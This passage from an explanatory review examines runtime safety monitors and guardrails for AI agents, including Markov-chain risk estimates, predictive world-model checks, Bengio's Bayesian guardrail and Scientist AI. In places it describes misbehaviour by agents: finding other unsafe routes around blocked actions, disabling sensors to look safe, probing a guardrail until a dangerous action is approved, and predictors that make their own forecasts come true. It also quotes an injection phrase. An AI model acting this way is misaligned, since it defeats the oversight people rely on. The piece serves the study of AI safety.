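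A recording contains far more detail than the rule requires, so Wang and Wei reduce each moment to three true-or-false facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of these facts is a state. Wang and Wei then count the moves between states. Of 184 recorded moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen", 31 led to the stove being on, so the probability of that move is 31/184, or 16.85 percent.

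The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, regardless of what happened earlier. Unlike an event tree, it can return to a state, so a small diagram can cover runs of any length.

Here is an invented chain with three states. The agent is away with the stove on, or it has come back and turned the stove off, or it has been away too long. The last two states end the run. Suppose the recordings contain 200 moves from the "away" state:

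| Next state | Moves | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Still away | 100 | 0.5 |
| Stove off | 80 | 0.4 |
| Away too long | 20 | 0.1 |

Let s be the probability that an agent who is away now never breaks the rule. Half the time the agent is still away at the next step, and its chance is then s again. So

s = 0.5 × s + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0

which gives s = 0.8. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would intervene, and one with a threshold of 0.7 would not.

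The same calculation works from earlier states. If an agent in the kitchen turns the stove off before leaving in 70 percent of cases and walks out first in the other 30 percent, its chance of staying safe is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. For larger chains, a program can solve the equations in advance, so the monitor only has to look up the answer.

### Unseen moves and small samples

If the recordings contain 50 moves from some state and none of them led to danger, the raw frequency is zero, and the monitor would treat the danger as impossible. Wang and Wei avoid this by smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every possible move. The probability of moving from state i to state j becomes

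(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of different moves that are possible from i. With three possible moves, the unseen danger gets a probability of 1/53, or 1.9 percent. The same rule gave the 1 in 502 chance of a surprise after 500 uneventful deletions. Moves that make no sense keep a probability of zero. A car that has crashed, for example, cannot go on to reach its destination.

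Wang and Wei also prove that, with enough recorded runs, there is a 95 percent chance that the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. An estimate of 0.85 would then be compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95. For the household tasks, the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

For driving, smoothing requires an impractically large number of runs, because the car remains in the same state more than 99.9 percent of the time. Wang and Wei use raw frequencies instead, which reduces the number to between 185 and 1,016, but they must again assume that unseen moves are impossible.

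The experiments used only 30 runs for each task or driving scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the results. Wang and Wei acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data. Probabilities estimated from 30 runs are very uncertain. If an accident happens in 3 of 30 independent runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 2 to 27 percent.

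### Warnings on the road and in the kitchen

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned before every violation and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The longest average warning time was 15.84 seconds, in a scenario where the car broke a rule about stopping at a yellow light.

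That was the best of seven scenarios. In three of them, the average warning was less than a second, and in one it was a hundredth of a second, too short to be useful. A higher threshold gave earlier warnings, up to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 75 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7.

Wang and Wei call the probabilities well calibrated. Their evidence is a left-turn test in which a slow car's estimated collision risk was 47 percent with nobody in the way and 57 percent when another road user had priority. The estimate rose when it should have, but checking its calibration would require comparing it with how often such cars crashed.

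The household agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt. The warning named the rule at risk, the current state and the predicted move towards danger, and the agent then decided what to do.

| Response to a low probability | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
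| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent and kept 80.4 percent of the baseline's task completion. This compares the same agent with and without the monitor, so it is evidence of the monitor's effect even if the probabilities behind the warnings are inaccurate. It doesn't show how much the Markov chain contributed, because Wang and Wei report no results for an agent that simply gets a safety reminder at every step.

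*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found runtime monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing safety in agents. But it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

### What the probability assumes

The probability can be wrong if the states leave out a relevant fact. In the stove example, an agent that left one minute ago and an agent that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, because the state includes only whether the time limit has passed. The invented chain would give both an 80 percent chance of staying safe. The sample-size guarantee doesn't cover this error, so more runs would only make the wrong figure more precise. The driving version avoids the problem by making a countdown part of the state. A ten-second deadline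 becomes 100 steps, and the probability can change at each one.

A missing fact can also be a common cause, like the technician's visit in the disk example. Suppose that in the recorded runs the agent usually left the kitchen only when a person was there, and the person often turned the stove off. The chain would then give "away" a high probability of ending safely. If the owner later told the agent to fetch every package immediately, whether or not anyone was in the kitchen, that estimate would be far too optimistic, because it is an observational probability rather than an interventional one.

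Pooling different kinds of tasks can also distort the counts. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) sorted the steps of 357 agent runs into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", according to what data the agent had accessed, which tools it had used and whether its actions were reversible. In the pooled data, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46 percent chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30 percent at the "critical" level. The mild level looked more dangerous because it was especially common in communication tasks, and every run of those tasks ended in a violation. Within each kind of task, higher levels were more dangerous. An agent at the mild level had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps in communication tasks, but less than 5 percent in system administration and debugging.

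Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each kind of task. In test runs, their monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (95 percent) and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs (12 percent). But in the full set of runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would have caught 97 percent of violations, with false alarms in 12 percent of safe runs, so the monitor's test results are weak evidence that watching the agent's steps adds anything to knowing the kind of task.

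They also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. This follows from the design of their chain, in which "violated" is the only state a run can never leave, and no state represents finishing the task. Removing "stove off" from the kitchen example would make an accident certain there too.

The models also assume that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. A statistical test rejected this assumption for Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, although a monitor that also used the previous state performed no better. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends testing this assumption before pooling counts, along with the assumption that the probabilities stay constant during a run. If either assumption fails its test, analysts should divide the recordings into more uniform groups.

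The counts also become outdated when the agent or its surroundings change. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that one diagram of possible moves fitted the recorded runs of four language models on the same benchmark. This suggests that an agent's tools, tasks and prompts shape its pattern of behaviour more than the underlying model does. But two agents can make the same moves with very different frequencies, so a company that replaces the model should still count the moves again.

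### Predictions in words and in numbers

Counting requires situations that recur, but an agent using a computer may never encounter exactly the same screen twice. Some monitors therefore use a world model to predict the result of a proposed action. This model is separate from any world model the agent has learned.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that writes its predictions in words. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main version of Python to get a single project running. The project works, but other software that needs the old version breaks, and the user may have to reinstall the system.

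Before each action, the predictor receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task and a list of safety policies. It predicts the immediate effect on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any policies the action would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations to a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

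Unlike the Markov chain, SafePred makes a separate prediction for each action the agent might take. But its score measures how severe the predicted violations are, not how probable, so it can't be checked against how often violations occur. In Chen and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o, the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies rose from 87 to 99 percent on one benchmark and from 55 to 98 percent on another. The agent also completed more tasks.

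*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the words with a compact state, a fixed-length list of numbers that a small neural network updates at every step. The network predicts the state that would follow the proposed action and calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger building up over the run. A check takes 25 milliseconds on average, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

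Lin and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using safe runs, so that only a chosen share of them would trigger an alarm. This works as long as new runs resemble the old ones. On the benchmark that supplied the training data, 3.7 percent of safe runs triggered false alarms. On another benchmark, with the same thresholds, 29.4 percent did.

They also tested SafePred and found that it flagged only 15 to 38 percent of unsafe runs, depending on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues instead measured how a live agent behaved with SafePred's guidance, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, each team found that its own monitor performed best, so independent tests would be useful.

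### Three ways to use a prediction

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three settings, using a predictor modelled on SafePred. In the first, the agent got no predictions. In the "informed" setting, it could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the "constrained" setting, the predictor checked proposed actions and blocked any it rated too risky, and the agent had to revise them.

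Four language models did digital office work and simulated household tasks, with the same model acting as both agent and predictor. The office score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, data and information sharing. The household figure is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the checks confirmed that it did so safely.

| | Office: none | Office: informed | Office: constrained | Household: none | Household: informed | Household: constrained |
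|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Compulsory checks raised the office safety score by 3 to 10 points for all four models. They also lowered the task completion score by 8 points for GLM and 5 for GPT-5.6-Terra. In the household tasks, only Gemini completed more tasks safely with compulsory checks. Optional predictions had no consistent benefit in either environment.

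Some of these differences may be noise. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower in the informed setting than with no predictor available, but the predictions can't have caused that drop because the model never queried the predictor.

The checks increased the number of tokens used (the word fragments that language models read and write). The constrained setting used 6.31 times as many tokens as the setting without predictions in the office tasks, and 3.15 times as many in the household tasks.

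Zhao and colleagues also gave seven models recorded runs and asked them to predict whether particular later actions would be risky, up to six actions ahead for office work and three for household tasks. Several models missed many more risks when predicting beyond the first action, even where their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy is misleading here because if, say, only 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never warns is right 95 percent of the time. Predicting further ahead is harder because the model has to predict what the agent will do next as well as the consequences.

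### When the predictions were corrupted

To find out whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues deliberately damaged them. These are the office results for Qwen:

| Feedback | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Genuine prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

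The agent's safety score still rose when Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation of the risk with a harmless, unrelated remark about the workspace. It also rose when they removed the explanation, garbled it or replaced it with filler. In all these cases, the program that blocked actions kept using the original risk judgement. The agent could therefore do without the explanation, but the forecast may still have helped by determining which actions to block.

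Reversing the prediction also reversed the risk judgement, so the program blocked actions that the predictor considered safe and allowed those it considered risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, though it should have fallen if the safety gain had come from picking out dangerous actions. The completion score fell to 13.7. With Gemini, the safety score reached 100 and the completion score fell to 4.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score is not evidence that a causal forecast made the agent safer.

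Dantas and colleagues describe a related problem in agents that handle customer transactions. Even with up to 94 percent of their unsafe actions blocked, the agents in most settings completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe routes.

There is some evidence that accurate forecasts can help. In the trial-run condition, the system carried out each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. This raised Gemini's safety score to 82.4, from 72.2 with ordinary predictions, and its completion score rose slightly. Removing or garbling the explanations also made Gemini less safe. But trial runs did not improve the safety scores of Qwen or GLM.

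Even a correct warning may not prevent harm. In one household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The predictor blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent again proposed pouring, the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

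Zhao and colleagues did not compare blocking based on forecasts with blocking the same number of actions at random, which would have tested the forecasts more directly. If agents were safer with forecast-based blocking than with random blocking and completed as much work, the difference would come from which actions were blocked.

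## A guardrail that weighs many theories of the world

The monitors for household and driving agents each used a single learned model to predict what an action leads to. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that nobody knows which model is right. They propose a guardrail, a program that would use many models at once to estimate the risk of an agent's action and block the action if the estimate is too high.

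Each model, called a theory, assigns a probability to everything the system might observe and a probability of harm to each action in each situation. Every theory starts with a prior weight, which reflects how plausible it is before any data come in. Bayes' theorem then multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the theory assigned to the data, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights.

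### Averaging and caution

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote may overrule that member. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but a large committee will include someone who expects disaster from almost anything. They compromise by taking a pessimistic theory seriously only if it is also fairly plausible.

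Suppose an agent wants to install an update on a company's server, and three theories fit the data so far. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update is routine | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| It conflicts with older software | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| It disables the backups | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.077. The cautious rule instead uses the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product. Here that is the theory about the backups, which gives 0.90. If the guardrail blocks anything above 0.2, it would allow the update using the average but block it using the cautious rule.

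For someone who accepts the weights, 0.077 is the probability of harm. The 0.90 is meant to be an upper bound on the probability of harm according to the true theory, whichever that is.

The ceiling can move abruptly. Suppose new evidence changes the weights to 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. The products become 0.007, 0.026 and 0.018, so the cautious rule now selects the second theory and the ceiling becomes 0.10. The average falls only from 0.077 to 0.051.

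### A bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues first assume that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process. They prove that after some finite number of observations, the cautious rule's estimate of the probability of harm is never lower than the probability under the true theory.

The proof depends on the true theory ending up with the largest weight, given enough data. Let w\* and h\* be the true theory's weight and probability of harm, and let w and h be the weight and probability of harm of the theory the rule picks.

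1. The rule picks the largest product, so w × h ≥ w\* × h\*.
2. The true theory has the largest weight, so w\* × h ≥ w × h.
3. Together these give w\* × h ≥ w\* × h\*, and therefore h ≥ h\*.

Step 2 can fail while data are scarce. Suppose a false theory has a weight of 0.98 and a harm probability of 0.05, while the true theory has a weight of 0.02 and a harm probability of 0.90. The products are 0.049 and 0.018. Because the false theory's product is larger, the rule reports 0.05 for an action with a 90 percent chance of causing harm. The theorem guarantees that such errors eventually stop, but it gives no time by which they will.

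How long the true theory takes to pull ahead depends on how differently the theories predict the data. Suppose a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a 60 percent chance. If the two theories start with equal weights, after 100 tosses the true theory's weight is about 7.7 times its rival's (a geometric mean). If accidents actually happen once in 10,000 cases and the rival theory puts the rate at once in 1,000, the same lead takes about 3,000 observations. A guardrail against disasters therefore has to distinguish theories that are among the slowest to separate, those that differ only about rare disasters.

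### A bound when the agent's actions shape the data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it does affects what it sees next. As a result, the true theory may never gain the largest weight, but Bengio and colleagues prove that it is unlikely to lose almost all the weight it started with.

The argument concerns the reciprocal of the true theory's weight. Suppose again that a coin is fair and that a rival theory gives heads an 80 percent chance. Both theories start with a weight of 0.5, so the reciprocal is 2.

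- After heads, the true theory's weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8) = 0.385, and the reciprocal is 2.6.
- After tails, its weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714, and the reciprocal is 1.4.

The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 2. In general, the reciprocal of the true theory's weight never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to twenty times its starting value, so there is at least a 95 percent chance that the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of its prior weight.

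This suggests a second cautious rule, which keeps a shortlist of theories and reports the highest probability of harm on it. The rule ranks the theories by weight. A theory makes the shortlist if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory above it. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure is never below the true theory's probability of harm, for any action at any time.

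For the server update, the three fractions are 1, 0.25/0.95 = 0.26, and 0.05. With α = 0.1, the shortlist leaves out the theory about the backups, and the guardrail reports 0.10. With α = 0.005, the shortlist includes all three, and the guardrail reports 0.90. If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.2, 95 percent confidence would require an α below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

A simpler bound divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. Here it gives 0.045 / 0.01 = 4.5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

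Both rules assume that the true theory is in the set and has a prior weight above zero. To choose α, the designer also needs a rough estimate of that weight, without knowing which theory is true.

### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each of ten features is either present or absent on each lever, and the agent can see which. A hidden list determines which features earn points. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all the theories have equal prior weight. Pulling a lever earns an average of one point for each listed feature it has, with random variation.

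If a single payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold equals the best lever's average payout in a typical game, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts up to 25 turns. The comparison covered 10,000 games and several limits on the acceptable risk of each action.

The shortlist rule's results depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked little and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The largest-product rule was about as restrictive as the shortlist with a low α, although the data weren't independent and its guarantee didn't apply.

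The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer caution to averaging when the agent also has to do useful work. The guarantee probably also did not cover the settings that allowed such work. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, it guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and 95 percent confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the shortlist's figure was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high overall rate came from safer levers. When the true probability was 0.5, the figure from a shortlist with a large α was usually too low.

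A fourth guardrail, which "cheated" by using the true theory, almost eliminated explosions when the limit was low but allowed many when the limit was 0.1 per action. If each of 25 actions has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 percent. Keeping the risk for a whole game to 5 percent would require a limit of about 0.2 percent per action.

### Scientist AI

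According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from donors, to build a safer kind of AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design, called Scientist AI.

Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement in ordinary language and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes this probability towards the Bayesian posterior over a vast set of causal models, each written as a program. Because the posterior averages over the models, a guardrail built on the Predictor would give a probability close to the 0.077 for the server update, not the 0.90. Any extra caution has to come from setting a strict limit on that probability.

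A language model trained to continue human text may learn to repeat falsehoods and imitate human goals. Scientist AI's training data would therefore distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". Measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs would enter the data as facts. Almost everything else would enter as a record that a source said something at a certain time.

For example, the data would correctly record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward is a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor must estimate its probability from all the evidence. During training, the possible explanations for why someone made a claim must always include that the claim is true. This gives the Predictor practice at judging facts in fields where nearly all the data are things people said.

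LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* suggests that this could also make the system harder to manipulate. The system would treat the words "ignore all previous instructions" only as a record that someone wrote them. But Bengio and colleagues say what the labelling must achieve without giving an algorithm for it, and a claim wrongly labelled as a fact would mislead the Predictor.

### Predictions that affect what they predict

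A predictor can be accurate by making its own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. To remove this incentive, Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Training uses a fixed dataset. If people observe the effects of an answer, those observations can enter the data for a later training run as ordinary records.

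The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats the release of an answer as an intervention, so for a bank it would estimate P(bank fails | do(release forecast q)). Suppose customers would rush to withdraw their money after any forecast above 50 percent. Forecasts of 5 percent and 95 percent might then both prove accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which to release. In the proposed design, ordinary program code around the Predictor chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm.

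The same code decides whether to release any answer at all. It compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it gives no answer:

increase in risk = ln(odds of harm with the answer) − ln(odds of harm without it)

The odds are p / (1 − p), and a negative result counts as zero. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a 55 percent chance that they would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, answering would multiply the odds of harm by 42, which raises the log odds by 3.7. If it were 25 percent, answering would multiply the odds by only 1.3, which raises the log odds by 0.25.

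On a log-odds scale, an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 causes a much larger increase than one that raises it from 25 to 30 percent, because it multiplies the odds by ten. It adds far less risk, though, so a designer who limits the increase in log-odds might want to limit the added probability as well.

The comparison also assumes that silence is the safe default, which would be wrong for a system whose answer could warn someone of danger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis. They also point out that many answers, each within the limit, could add up to a large risk.

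### How rarely training would produce a dangerous Predictor

Even if training doesn't reward causing harm, it might by chance produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the way that allows a disaster. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after the guardrail has checked them, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit over the whole period of use.

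Their theorem groups Predictors into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is a limit on how many times larger training makes that share within any band. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. A low bound therefore depends on C and R actually being small.

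Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, where the guardrail would have to approve 100 damaging messages to each user. If 1 percent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

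Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is misleading, like the calculation for three pumps whose cables shared a tray, because one systematic error, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, R would be at least about one in 1,000. They reply that such an error would tend to conflict with other evidence and so increase the training error, and that it should be rare among Predictors with the same training error. That may be true, but they have not measured how rare such errors are.

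The argument for a small C is that training gets no signal about consequences, so nothing directly drives it to search for dangerous Predictors. Dangerous Predictors could still share some feature that training happens to favour. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

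Scientist AI's probabilities depend on its evidence and its prior, so they can differ from the true chances. If no record suggests that two medicines are fatal in combination, a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could give the combination a low risk. Patients might die, yet the Predictor would not count as dangerous, because the definition of "dangerous" uses the same posterior.

The theorem also does not cover scattered honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people misusing honest answers. Nor does it cover hostile queries, deliberately manipulated training data or agents built around the Predictor. The exclusion of agents matters because, according to Be Giant, the system's first job will be to monitor other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block their risky actions.

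### If the true theory is missing

The 2024 bounds do concern harm under the true theory, but they fail if the true theory has no prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong with a fair coin and a prior that considers only two biased ones. Suppose one theory gives heads a 60 percent chance and the other gives it 40 percent. The ratio of their weights is then

1.5^(heads − tails)

After 1,000 tosses, heads could easily lead by 30, which would favour the first theory by about 190,000 to 1. If the tosses continue, tails will eventually lead by as much, then heads again, and so on. The guardrail would assign almost all its probability to each false theory in turn. If only one of them implied that an action was dangerous, the guardrail's verdict on that action would keep changing.

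When one wrong theory predicts the data best, the weight concentrates on it. That theory may predict everyday events very well but be badly wrong about a rare accident.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond by allowing any causal model that can be written as a program and giving each a prior weight above zero. This covers every known scientific model, so the true theory is much less likely to be missing, but its prior weight may be tiny. If each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight, a theory that takes 1,000 bits starts with a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹. To guarantee that this theory stays on the shortlist, α would have to be even smaller, and the list could then include an enormous number of theories, some of which predict disaster from almost any action.

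Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest working with partial theories, much as people tell themselves stories about what could go wrong before doing something risky. They have not yet derived a bound for such theories. They also leave open how to limit overcaution, but suggest that the agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

### Estimating the posterior

Even if the true theory is in the set, no computer could calculate exact weights for so many theories. Both papers propose training a neural network to approximate the answer. Researchers have done this for some smaller problems, such as inferring causal graphs from data. Existing language models are not a ready substitute. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that the models they tested didn't consistently adjust their confidence as Bayesian theory requires. Those models are now old and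 were not trained for this task, so the result is weak evidence of what a purpose-built Predictor could do.

Bengio and colleagues reply that accuracy should improve with more data and computing power, and that designers can allow for the remaining error by setting stricter limits. Stricter limits work less well against an agent that looks for errors. If the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000, an agent that tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved.

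The network might also contain knowledge that does not appear in its answers. The design therefore includes an Explainer, which generates intermediate statements that could support an answer. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and people can inspect the chain. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves the problem only partly, because some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words.

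### What counts as harm, and what causes it

Definitions of harm are contested, so both papers leave the choice to the designers. In Scientist AI, designers would describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the Predictor would spread its probability over the possible interpretations. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They consider an imperfect definition good enough here because it affects only the guardrail and is never a goal of training. This is reasonable for the Predictor alone, but weaker if the Predictor guards a separate agent, which might find harmful actions that the definition doesn't cover.

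Data about harm can mislead too. While the sensors work, a theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the sensors record harm make identical predictions, so the data can't favour the first. An agent could then appear safe by disabling a sensor. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α keeps both theories on the shortlist. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

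Passive data cause a similar problem for claims about interventions. In the disk example, two offices had identical logs, but deleting every folder would lose work 5 percent of the time in one and 1.8 percent in the other. The theories of the two offices give the logs the same probability, so more logs never change their relative weights. The bound for independent data excludes such cases by assuming that no two theories predict the same data, but the shortlist bound allows them. If the two theories start with equal weight, averaging puts the chance of losing work at 3.4 percent, while a shortlist with a small α gives the more cautious 5 percent. The drawback of the shortlist is that someone can invent a hidden common cause for almost any record, and each such theory that keeps enough weight makes the guardrail more restrictive.

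Scientist AI's training data would include the results of scientific experiments, so the data would not be entirely passive. Bengio and colleagues also suggest training on statements written with do(), and on simple artificial situations in which a prediction changes the outcome. They assume that the causal mechanisms of the past will also govern the future. Their formal language doesn't include do() statements, which they leave to later work.

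### Evidence since July 2026

The July 2026 paper contains no experiments. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system. In late November, LawZero's research page listed no test of a Scientist AI, but it also omitted the July paper, so it may be incomplete. Be Giant reported that month that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

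Some of the claims could be tested before a full system exists. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an ordinary language model further on the labelled data, then checking whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely. They also propose asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said. If a Predictor gave "X" a high probability merely because many people had claimed X, it would have failed to learn the difference between a fact and a reported claim.

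## Climate scenarios published without probabilities

A Bayesian guardrail has to give every theory a starting weight before it can estimate a risk. In 2000, by contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of the world's greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to give any of them a probability.

A causal structure can be useful without probabilities. The arrows of an influence diagram can show that a program has no incentive to manipulate its users before anyone has estimated any probabilities. Similarly, a set of scenarios can show planners what drives emissions, how far apart the outcomes are, and which defences would work in all of them. People who want to leave out probabilities usually argue that any probability would be a guess that readers would mistake for knowledge.

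### Why the panel gave no probabilities

The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000) begins with four storylines, short narratives about how the world could develop. They differ in whether the world becomes more global or more regional, and in whether people put economic growth or social and environmental goals first. In the A1 storyline, trade and technology spread quickly, incomes rise and population growth slows. The team used six computer models to turn the narratives into emissions scenarios. They ran each storyline through several models, so the spread of results also reflects differences between the models.

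The team's instructions ruled out new climate policies. Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, object that this makes some scenarios implausible. In the greenest storyline, for example, governments act against acid rain but ignore the climate. That would be a strange prediction, but it makes sense as an intervention, because the modellers exclude new climate policies to find out what emissions would be without them. Any probability for one of these scenarios would therefore have been conditional on governments taking no new climate action.

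The IPCC explained in its 2001 assessment why it refused to assign probabilities to its scenarios. Its *Scenarios* argues that the distant future of society is indeterminate, so nobody can rigorously assign probabilities to assumptions about population, growth and technology. Analysts had also adopted one of the panel's 1992 scenarios as their preferred reference, although a 1995 review urged them to consider the full range. Publishing several baselines without favouring any would make it harder for analysts to settle on one.

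The scenarios also lacked probabilities for a practical reason. According to the IPCC (2007), the lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted to pass the panel's review.

### The exchange in *Nature*

The 2001 assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, raising the top of the range from 3.5°C. In *Nature* that May, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that readers given such a range would choose whichever scenario they liked or assume that all were equally likely. He thought that experts should estimate the probabilities, however subjectively, because they would do it better than the users. In a later article, he pointed out that telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless without saying how probable that is.

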